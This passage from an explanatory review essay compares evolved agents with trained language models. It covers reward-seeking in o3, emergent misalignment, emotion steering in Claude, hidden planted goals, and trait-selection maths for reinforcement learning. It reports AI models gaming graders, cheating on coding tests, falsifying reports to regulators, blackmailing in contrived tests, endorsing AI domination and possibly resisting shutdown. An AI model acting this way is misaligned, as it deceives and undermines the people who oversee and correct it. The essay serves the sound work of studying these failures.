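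| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed the late version's behaviour. The documents did not teach it to break promises, because it had done so about as often before reading them. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The late version again showed a much larger difference than the early version in a second test, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

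### Could something else explain the trend?

Højmark and colleagues first checked their measure on models with known loyalties. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified all three correctly. On the other three tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The unmodified model already leaned towards the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this. The measure therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom the model ultimately favours.

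They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by cheating. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those cheats.

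The gap might have grown because later versions of o3 were better at recalling the documents, which they mentioned more often even when their reasoning was equally long. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. But this filter kept no more than 1.1 per cent of the early version's runs on any of the ten tasks added to the original four, so the control is weaker than the high probability suggests. The gap also grew when they compared runs of similar length and when they used plain percentages instead of logarithms.

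Another possibility is that a grader is closer in meaning to programming than users or executives are, so a model that thinks more about code also thinks more about graders. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide but have not done so.

The experiment could have produced evidence against the theory of reward-seeking, since the gap might have stayed flat or grown equally for every party. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the growth is weaker, because it comes from a single run in which the model was also becoming more capable. The cheating models help here, because each is compared with the same model before that training.

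The results don't show why a model follows its grader. It may favour approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that researchers have not distinguished them carefully enough.

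### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one bad practice could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, on code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

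According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational result suggests that practice in writing flawed code is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on what an example implies about its writer. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, which isn't true of someone who writes one for a class.

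*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. Artificially activating this feature in the original model pushed it towards misaligned answers. The paper's explanation is that training on insecure code strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate.

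*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* explains why bad behavior spreads beyond the subject a model was trained on. A model can learn to behave badly on that subject alone, but the general solution, behaving badly across subjects, turned out to be more stable and more efficient. The two explanations fit together if a ready-made character provides the general solution. Experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict the effect.

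The effect also depends on what a model has learned before. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any harmful training and found that it predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes studies in which models trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports also became misaligned, and this misalignment could spread to very different prompts.

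Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With lengths equalised, models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual score can shift substantially when a different judge marks the same answers, and that it fails to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also says the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested.

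Unlike the agents that cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, these models had changed weights and gave the bad answers in fresh conversations. That is some evidence of a changed value. But if the explanation based on characters is right, the value is a role that the model now plays by default.

### Emotion inside a language model

Researchers built an emotion mechanism into the robots with artificial hormones. Language models instead learn representations of emotion from text, and researchers can now find and alter these representations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did so with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

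They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling each one. For each emotion *e*, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions:

v<sub>e</sub> = ā<sub>e</sub> − ā

The researchers represented each emotion as a direction in the model's internal activity and removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. To check that the directions captured meaning rather than wording, they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" direction became more active when the dose was dangerous.

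They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score low (−0.74).

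To test whether the directions affect choices or only correlate with them, the researchers added them while the model read half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity chosen half the time against an equal rival would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction closely followed its original correlation with preference (0.85). The researchers added every direction at the same strength, so a general disturbance can't explain why some raised scores and others lowered them. Cañamero's constant dose of pleasure served a similar purpose.

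This result doesn't establish that the model's values changed. The researchers added each direction to the words that described an activity, so the model may have read the activity as more hostile. If so, a model that consistently avoids hostile activities would avoid that activity without any change in its values.

The results of behavioral tests are harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the directions also affected rates of blackmail, reward hacking and flattery. In the blackmail test, the model could use knowledge of an affair as leverage. According to The Decoder, strengthening the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. A moderate increase in "angry" also led to more blackmail, but a large increase made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair as leverage.

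Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that strengthening an emotion did not always push behaviour further in the same direction. Some emotions improved both a model's abilities and its safety. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of all nine models tested.

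The hormone in Avila-García and Cañamero's prey robot took several seconds to fade, so the robot stayed wary after the predator had gone. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude. Claude's emotion representations track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and the model can recover earlier ones by attending to earlier text. The researchers call these "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply that Claude feels anything.

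### Are planted goals too artificial?

Experiments with planted goals are useful only if those goals resemble the ones that arise unplanned, and there is good evidence that they often don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of their originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the extra training had been about. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and aims, so its traces should be weaker and more spread out, and a tool that easily finds planted goals might miss natural ones.

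Training a goal into a model can also make the goal harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which scored 85.7 per cent of the original model's level for conversation and 46.7 per cent for how natural their reasoning looked. One model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Retraining the models with paired answers repaired much of the damage, and one tool for reading internal activity recovered the rules better in the models that had regained the most ability.

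Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained model with its original. If W₀ stands for the original's weights and W₁ for the trained model's, the blend is

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁.

If *q* is 0.7, for example, the model keeps 70 per cent of every change. The researcher looks for a value of *q* that preserves the planted behaviour and undoes most of the damage.

A defender of planted goals can point out that experimenters don't choose everything in these studies.

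| Study | What the experimenters chose | What they did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' audit | The objective and its concealment | Which internal mechanism carries it |
| Betley and colleagues' retrained GPT-4o | Insecure code | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
| Langosco and colleagues' agents | A reward for the coin, and its place in training | Running right |
| Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 | The beliefs about each party's wishes | The growing tendency to follow the grader |

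The last two studies answer the objection best, because nobody trained their agents to run to the right or to prefer the grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that the loyalties they planted are probably surface patterns rather than deep preferences. They trust the method more because it also gave sensible results for o3 and Redwood's cheating models. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding models for cheating led to misaligned behaviour on other kinds of prompt. That result makes the spread that Betley and colleagues saw seem less peculiar to insecure code.

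*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how language models acquire values after their initial training on text. Most of the values came from the stage in which models imitate example answers. A later stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed little with the usual data, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values. When the researchers widened the difference, this stage could override the earlier values. These findings give some support to experiments that plant a goal through demonstrations, since ordinary models also acquire values by imitating examples, though the experiments use far narrower ones.

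That support doesn't extend to goals that develop through reinforcement learning, as the late o3's attention to its grader apparently did. Researchers could compare planted and natural goals directly by taking an early version of a model, planting the same preference for the grader that a later version had developed on its own, and adjusting the planting until both versions scored alike on Højmark and colleagues' measure. Blind auditors would then examine both. If they found the planted preference much more often, success rates from planted goals would overstate how often auditors can find natural ones.

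## What carries over from built and evolved agents to trained ones

No one deliberately designed the late o3 to attend to its grader. Seven years before Højmark and colleagues measured this attention, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could give a model goals its designers never chose. Evolution was one of their main examples.

### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes evolution as a search that favours organisms with high genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, simply carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce. Humans plan, but mostly for things like food, comfort and affection, and many use contraception. Evolution's search for fitness has therefore produced agents that pursue other goals. Training also searches, through the possible weights of a neural network, and might likewise produce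 a model with an objective of its own.

They also explained why a substitute goal might work better than the original. An infant that cared only about its genetic fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its number of descendants before it had any reason to protect its feet. Pain gives a real infant that reason immediately. The thirst penalty found by Singh, Lewis and Barto helped their agents in the same way.

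Judged by the standards applied to robots, human evolution shows that selection can produce agents whose aims differ from the criterion of selection. The same has happened in simulations. In Kanagawa and Doya's, for example, prey evolved a liking for the sight of pitfalls that killed many of them. But one species can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens in processes other than evolution.

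### How the processes differ

Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score and then adjusts all the weights at once. The table compares gradient descent with the two kinds of evolution in the earlier experiments.

| | Evolution of rewards | Evolution of policies | Training by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Kanagawa and Doya's prey | André and Nolfi's robots | A language model learning to write code |
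| What selection favours | Animals that survive and breed | Controllers with high fitness | Changes to the weights that make rewarded outputs more likely |
| What passes on | A few reward weights, while each newborn's network starts at random | The controller's connection weights | All the weights, from one update to the next |
| Where reward acts | On learning within each life | Nowhere, since only fitness counts | On the policy, at every update |
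| Knowledge at the start | Inherited tastes only | Ancestors' habits | Much of what people have written |
| Can researchers read the internals? | The reward weights easily, the learned network with difficulty | With effort, because the networks are small | Partly, with tools that can miss a goal |

The difference in starting knowledge may matter most. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a language model may therefore strengthen a character it can already play, whereas the prey had no such repertoire at birth and had to build their behaviour from nothing.

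Trained models also have ancestors of a kind, because developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers but not yet from reward. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving the prompts out did not. The traits are inherited through text, but researchers can't yet say which features of the text carry them.

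### Pope's and Turner's objections

In essays from 2022 and 2023, Quintin Pope objects to comparing training with human evolution. He argues that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly, by shaping learning rules and reward circuits, and each person's brain then learned from those rewards. Training shapes the policy itself, so its human counterpart is what one person learns in a lifetime.

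People come to love ice cream by eating it, because their reward circuits respond. People often describe this taste as an ancestral goal that misfired in the modern world, but no one who has it learned to eat in the ancestral environment. The closest AI counterpart is a model that keeps doing what developers rewarded it for doing, which is unsurprising.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, and that an agent can learn from reward without representing it. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) uses one of Turner's examples, a robot with an internal rule to grab whatever looks like trash near the centre of its view. Each reward for tidying strengthens this rule. The robot may end up caring about trash, or about nothing in particular, but it has no automatic reason to care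 about the reward.

Pope's objection weakens the human example more than it weakens Hubinger and colleagues' conclusion from it. André and Nolfi's cloned robots had no reward circuits and learned nothing during their lives, so selection shaped their policies directly, yet it is still unclear whether they favoured freeing a partner or just being near something blue. Gradient descent also shaped the CoinRun agent's policy directly, and the agent ran past the coin. A mismatch between criterion and goal therefore doesn't require evolution's two levels. Pope's objection does rule out using the human case to estimate how large or how likely the mismatch will be in a trained model.

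Turner's objection also doesn't remove the main worry. If training doesn't automatically make a model pursue its reward, it doesn't automatically make the model pursue what the designers wanted the reward to encourage either. His objection is stronger against the narrower prediction that a capable model will naturally come to seek reward for its own sake, but even there the kind of training matters. In the discussion under Turner's later essay *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, one participant concedes, "You train for agency, you might well get agency," about a powerful AI that learns for a very long time from the outcomes of its actions in rich environments.

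### True fitness and an organism's estimate of it

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "goal" for two quantities that *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) distinguishes. True fitness is an organism's expected rate of reproduction, which depends on everything that affects reproduction. The organism can't access true fitness directly, but it has an internal estimate of it, built from what it can sense and spread across many processes in its body.

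In van Hateren's theory, a high estimate leads the organism to change little, while a low one leads it to vary its behaviour more, because carrying on as before would probably end badly. Evolution improves the estimate only until it is good enough, so the estimate can still miss something that matters, measure something inaccurately, or include something irrelevant.

In a trained model, the counterpart of true fitness is the reward that the training program calculates. The counterpart of the estimate, if there is one, is whatever the model uses internally to tell better outcomes from worse. Hubinger and colleagues claim that a model may develop such an internal standard and that it may differ from the reward. Turner claims that nothing makes the standard match the reward and that a model may not have one at all. These claims are compatible, but the researchers still disagree about what models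 usually develop in place of a standard that matches the reward, which only experiments on trained models can settle.

Applied to error correction, Pope's objection is that errors should persist less often under gradient descent than under natural selection. Natural selection corrects a bad estimate slowly, through the number of offspring that whole organisms leave. Gradient descent can adjust any weight that contributed to a low reward, thousands of times in one training run. But it corrects only errors that reduce reward during training. The CoinRun agent's forecast of reward ignored the coin and responded to the wall, so it missed a relevant factor and included an irrelevant one. Neither error reduced the agent's reward during training, because the coin lay next to the wall.

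Van Hateren is cautious about extending his theory to machines. Random change usually fails, and in his theory it is beneficial overall only because an organism that happens on a good variant can multiply exponentially. He doubts that people would accept machines that reproduce without limit, and he leaves open whether goals that don't serve reproduction could be stable. The distinction between a criterion and an agent's estimate of it is useful even if the rest of the theory applies only to living things.

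### How a trait spreads during training

Researchers have begun to replace the analogy with measurements of what training does. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Its basic quantities are how common a trait is in a model, called the trait's rate, and the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. They aim to measure these pressures so that people who disagree about whether training favours misaligned traits can test their arguments.

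A closely related calculation comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and T is the average of *s* over everything the model might produce. The weight ω is an output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. The last term accounts for changes in an output's score, which can happen when researchers measure a trait inside the network. It is zero for traits they can measure from the text alone.

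Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20 per cent of its answers to a coding problem. The reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests. One update multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.2 and that of each failing answer by 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grader, passes | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Mentions the grader, fails | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
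| No mention, passes | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| No mention, fails | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

Mentions of the grader rose from 20 to 22 per cent, which matches the covariance: 0.22 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.02. The reward was not based on these mentions. They spread because answers that included them passed 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for other answers. If both kinds had passed equally often, the rate would have stayed at 20 per cent. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

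The equation was tested on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with someone's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and each condition had three runs. When suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the model did not learn to follow wrong ones. At 50 per cent, one run ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 per cent, two runs did.

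The equation accounted for the average change in each condition to within 0.016. Because the equation is true by definition, a mismatch could only have come from sampling or measurement error, so the close match is not strong support. The example is also an odd case of hitchhiking. With four options, following a suggestion that is right 75 per cent of the time brings three times as much reward as guessing. The model was therefore learning a shortcut that increased its reward, whereas floppy ears did not improve the foxes' chances of being bred.

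A second experiment came closer to a prediction, because its result could have turned out otherwise. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it trained on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker, until both levelled off after three to five updates.

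### From accounting to forecasting

The Price equation needs the probabilities after an update, so it can explain a change but not forecast one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast from the model's state before reinforcement learning begins. If a fraction π of outputs show a behaviour, and their average advantage over the group is Ā, the behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

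Δθ = κηπĀ,

where κη is a constant of the training method. If the behaviour's rewards are *g* standard deviations above those of the alternatives, its advantage over the group average is g(1 − π), and the growth is proportional to gπ(1 − π). Across 318 training runs, combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage gave better predictions than starting frequency alone.

Under this formula, how fast a trait spreads depends on how common it already is, which is not true of natural selection in the same way. A gene whose carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring multiplies its odds by 1.1 each generation, however common it is. In training, a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of outputs grows about 25 times more slowly, in log-odds, than an equally useful one that appears in half of them (0.0099 against 0.25). Training can strengthen only what the model already tries, so a rare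 trait stays rare for longer than a biologist would expect. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

A trait's correlation with reward may not even predict whether training increases or decreases the trait. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compares policy-gradient training with Russell Lande's equation from quantitative genetics, in which the response to selection depends on both the selection pressure and the available variation. Similarly, a training update changes a network more easily in some directions than in others. A trait that correlates with low reward overall can therefore increase at first if it correlates with high reward along the directions in which the network changes most. A measure that accounted for this predicted correctly, in all three settings tested, whether answers would initially get longer or shorter.

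### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because every training environment has a reward.

To see why, suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of practice, split evenly across environments. A local strategy, which works in only one environment, takes 50 rounds to master. A general strategy takes 400, which can come from any mixture of environments. With one environment, the model masters the local strategy long before the general one. With 100 environments, each local strategy gets only 10 rounds, while the general strategy still gets all 1,000. Once there are more than 20 environments, no local strategy gets the 50 rounds it needs. If practice in one environment didn't help in the others, the general strategy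 would also get only 10 useful rounds in each of the 100 environments and would lose its advantage.

*Physics of RL* presents a more detailed toy model that supports the same conclusion. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds can improve with practice and carry over between similar environments. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant. The essay lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help a model when it does reason about reward.

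Readers of the essay raised an objection that matters more than any of these assumptions. The prediction is about generality, but arithmetic and careful reading of instructions also work across environments, and neither is reward-seeking. Variety could therefore equally strengthen habits that developers want. Another reader pointed out that a reward-seeker still needs the local skills to earn its reward, so thinking about reward may just be extra work.

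The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the prediction about variety, because the study didn't compare different amounts of it and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in many ways. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of updates on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, and measure whom each copy tries to please.

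The prediction resembles Singh, Lewis and Barto's finding that the best reward captured what their grid worlds had in common and left the agents to learn local facts. Variety separates common facts from local ones in both cases, but for different reasons. In their experiments, only the reward carried over from one agent's life to the next, so a local fact in the reward would have misled the next agent. A language model stores general and local lessons in the same weights and can keep both. It learns the local ones poorly only if it gets too little practice, which is why the prediction has to be made for a fixed amount of computing.

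The earlier result was also partly built into the experiment, because the reward could depend on thirst but not on location. Researchers could easily test the common idea by adding location as an input and varying the number of worlds. The best reward should be tied to the squares that hold food and water if there is only one world, and should depend on hunger and thirst again if there are many.

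### Designs that transfer

Experimental designs transfer best because they depend on what the experimenter controls, not on what the agent is made of. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin puts two goals that coincided in training into conflict, and an experimenter can do the same by moving a robot's food. A language model may recognise such a test, so Højmark and colleagues altered the model's beliefs instead.

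The practice of rerunning an agent's whole history also carries over to trained agents. Two of Kanagawa and Doya's five default runs produced prey that liked seeing predators, so any single run would have been misleading. Language models can vary as much. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one group professed love for the universe, and others produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a self-chosen reward probably exaggerates the spread. But *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) argues that reporting only average or best results hides the range of behaviour in reinforcement learning generally. The largest models are too expensive to train 60 times, so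 findings about them, including the trend in o3, often rest on one run.

Researchers can also borrow the practice of rerunning an agent's history with one influence changed. Engels and Nanda did this by replacing the teacher and keeping the same prompts.

### Hypotheses worth testing

The mechanisms found in evolved agents are worth looking for in trained ones, though they may not be there. Shielding is a good candidate. In Ackley and Littman's account, a good instinct protected a bad internal judgement from selection, because the agent ate regardless of how it valued food. GRPO, a common training method, has a similar limitation. It compares several answers to the same prompt and strengthens those with above-average reward, so when every answer earns the same reward, the comparison changes nothing. A model that passes every test could therefore keep a mistaken goal indefinitely. Experimenters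 could plant a wrong goal in a model, train the model until its behaviour was perfect, and check whether further training removed the goal or only stopped it from showing.

André and Nolfi's failure to evolve reciprocity suggests another hypothesis, that training seldom produces a strategy whose early, clumsy versions earn no reward. The formula for rare behaviours also supports this. But a language model may not have to discover reciprocity, because people have written about it and the model can start from a finished version. Researchers could test how much the starting frequency matters by adding examples of a strategy to the training text at several frequencies, then applying identical reinforcement learning.

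### Conclusions that do not transfer

Numerical results from evolved populations don't transfer to language models, because they depend on mutation rates, population sizes and ways of dying that language models don't have. Hamilton's rule also gives no reason to expect copies of one model to help one another, even though they are as alike as clones. The rule predicts cooperation among clones because helping leaves more copies of the genes for helping. In ordinary training, a copy gains nothing by helping another unless the developer's reward counts the other's success. Copies may still cooperate, but researchers would have to test whether they do.

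Simulated animals that didn't avoid death left fewer descendants, whereas a language model usually faces no such risk in training. If a model resists being shut down, the likelier causes are the human writing it was trained on and the fact that staying on helps it finish a task. This resistance could be just as dangerous as an evolved drive to survive, but removing it would take different measures.

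Lessons from bodily needs also transfer poorly. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a drive works more like a limit to respect than a quantity to maximise. Suppose an animal gains 10 units of food on each foraging trip, at a 4 per cent risk of death, and must keep its average daily risk to 2 per cent. Its best plan is to forage on half of its days, chosen at random. No single reward number makes that mixture strictly better than both always foraging and never foraging, because a mixture's value lies between the values of its parts. Most language models train on scores without any such limit, so the robot experiments don't imply that their preferences will fade once satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses hunger as an analogy for unintended preferences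 that developers could satisfy with few resources. Finding out whether a particular model has such preferences requires measuring that model.

Knowing which traits training favoured is also not enough to infer what a model will do after training. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. It adds that accounts based on selection leave out reflection. A language model can reason about its own aims and may revise them, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's prey could not think about whether they wanted to fear predators. No experiment on evolved robots could have shown what happens when a model reflects in this way.
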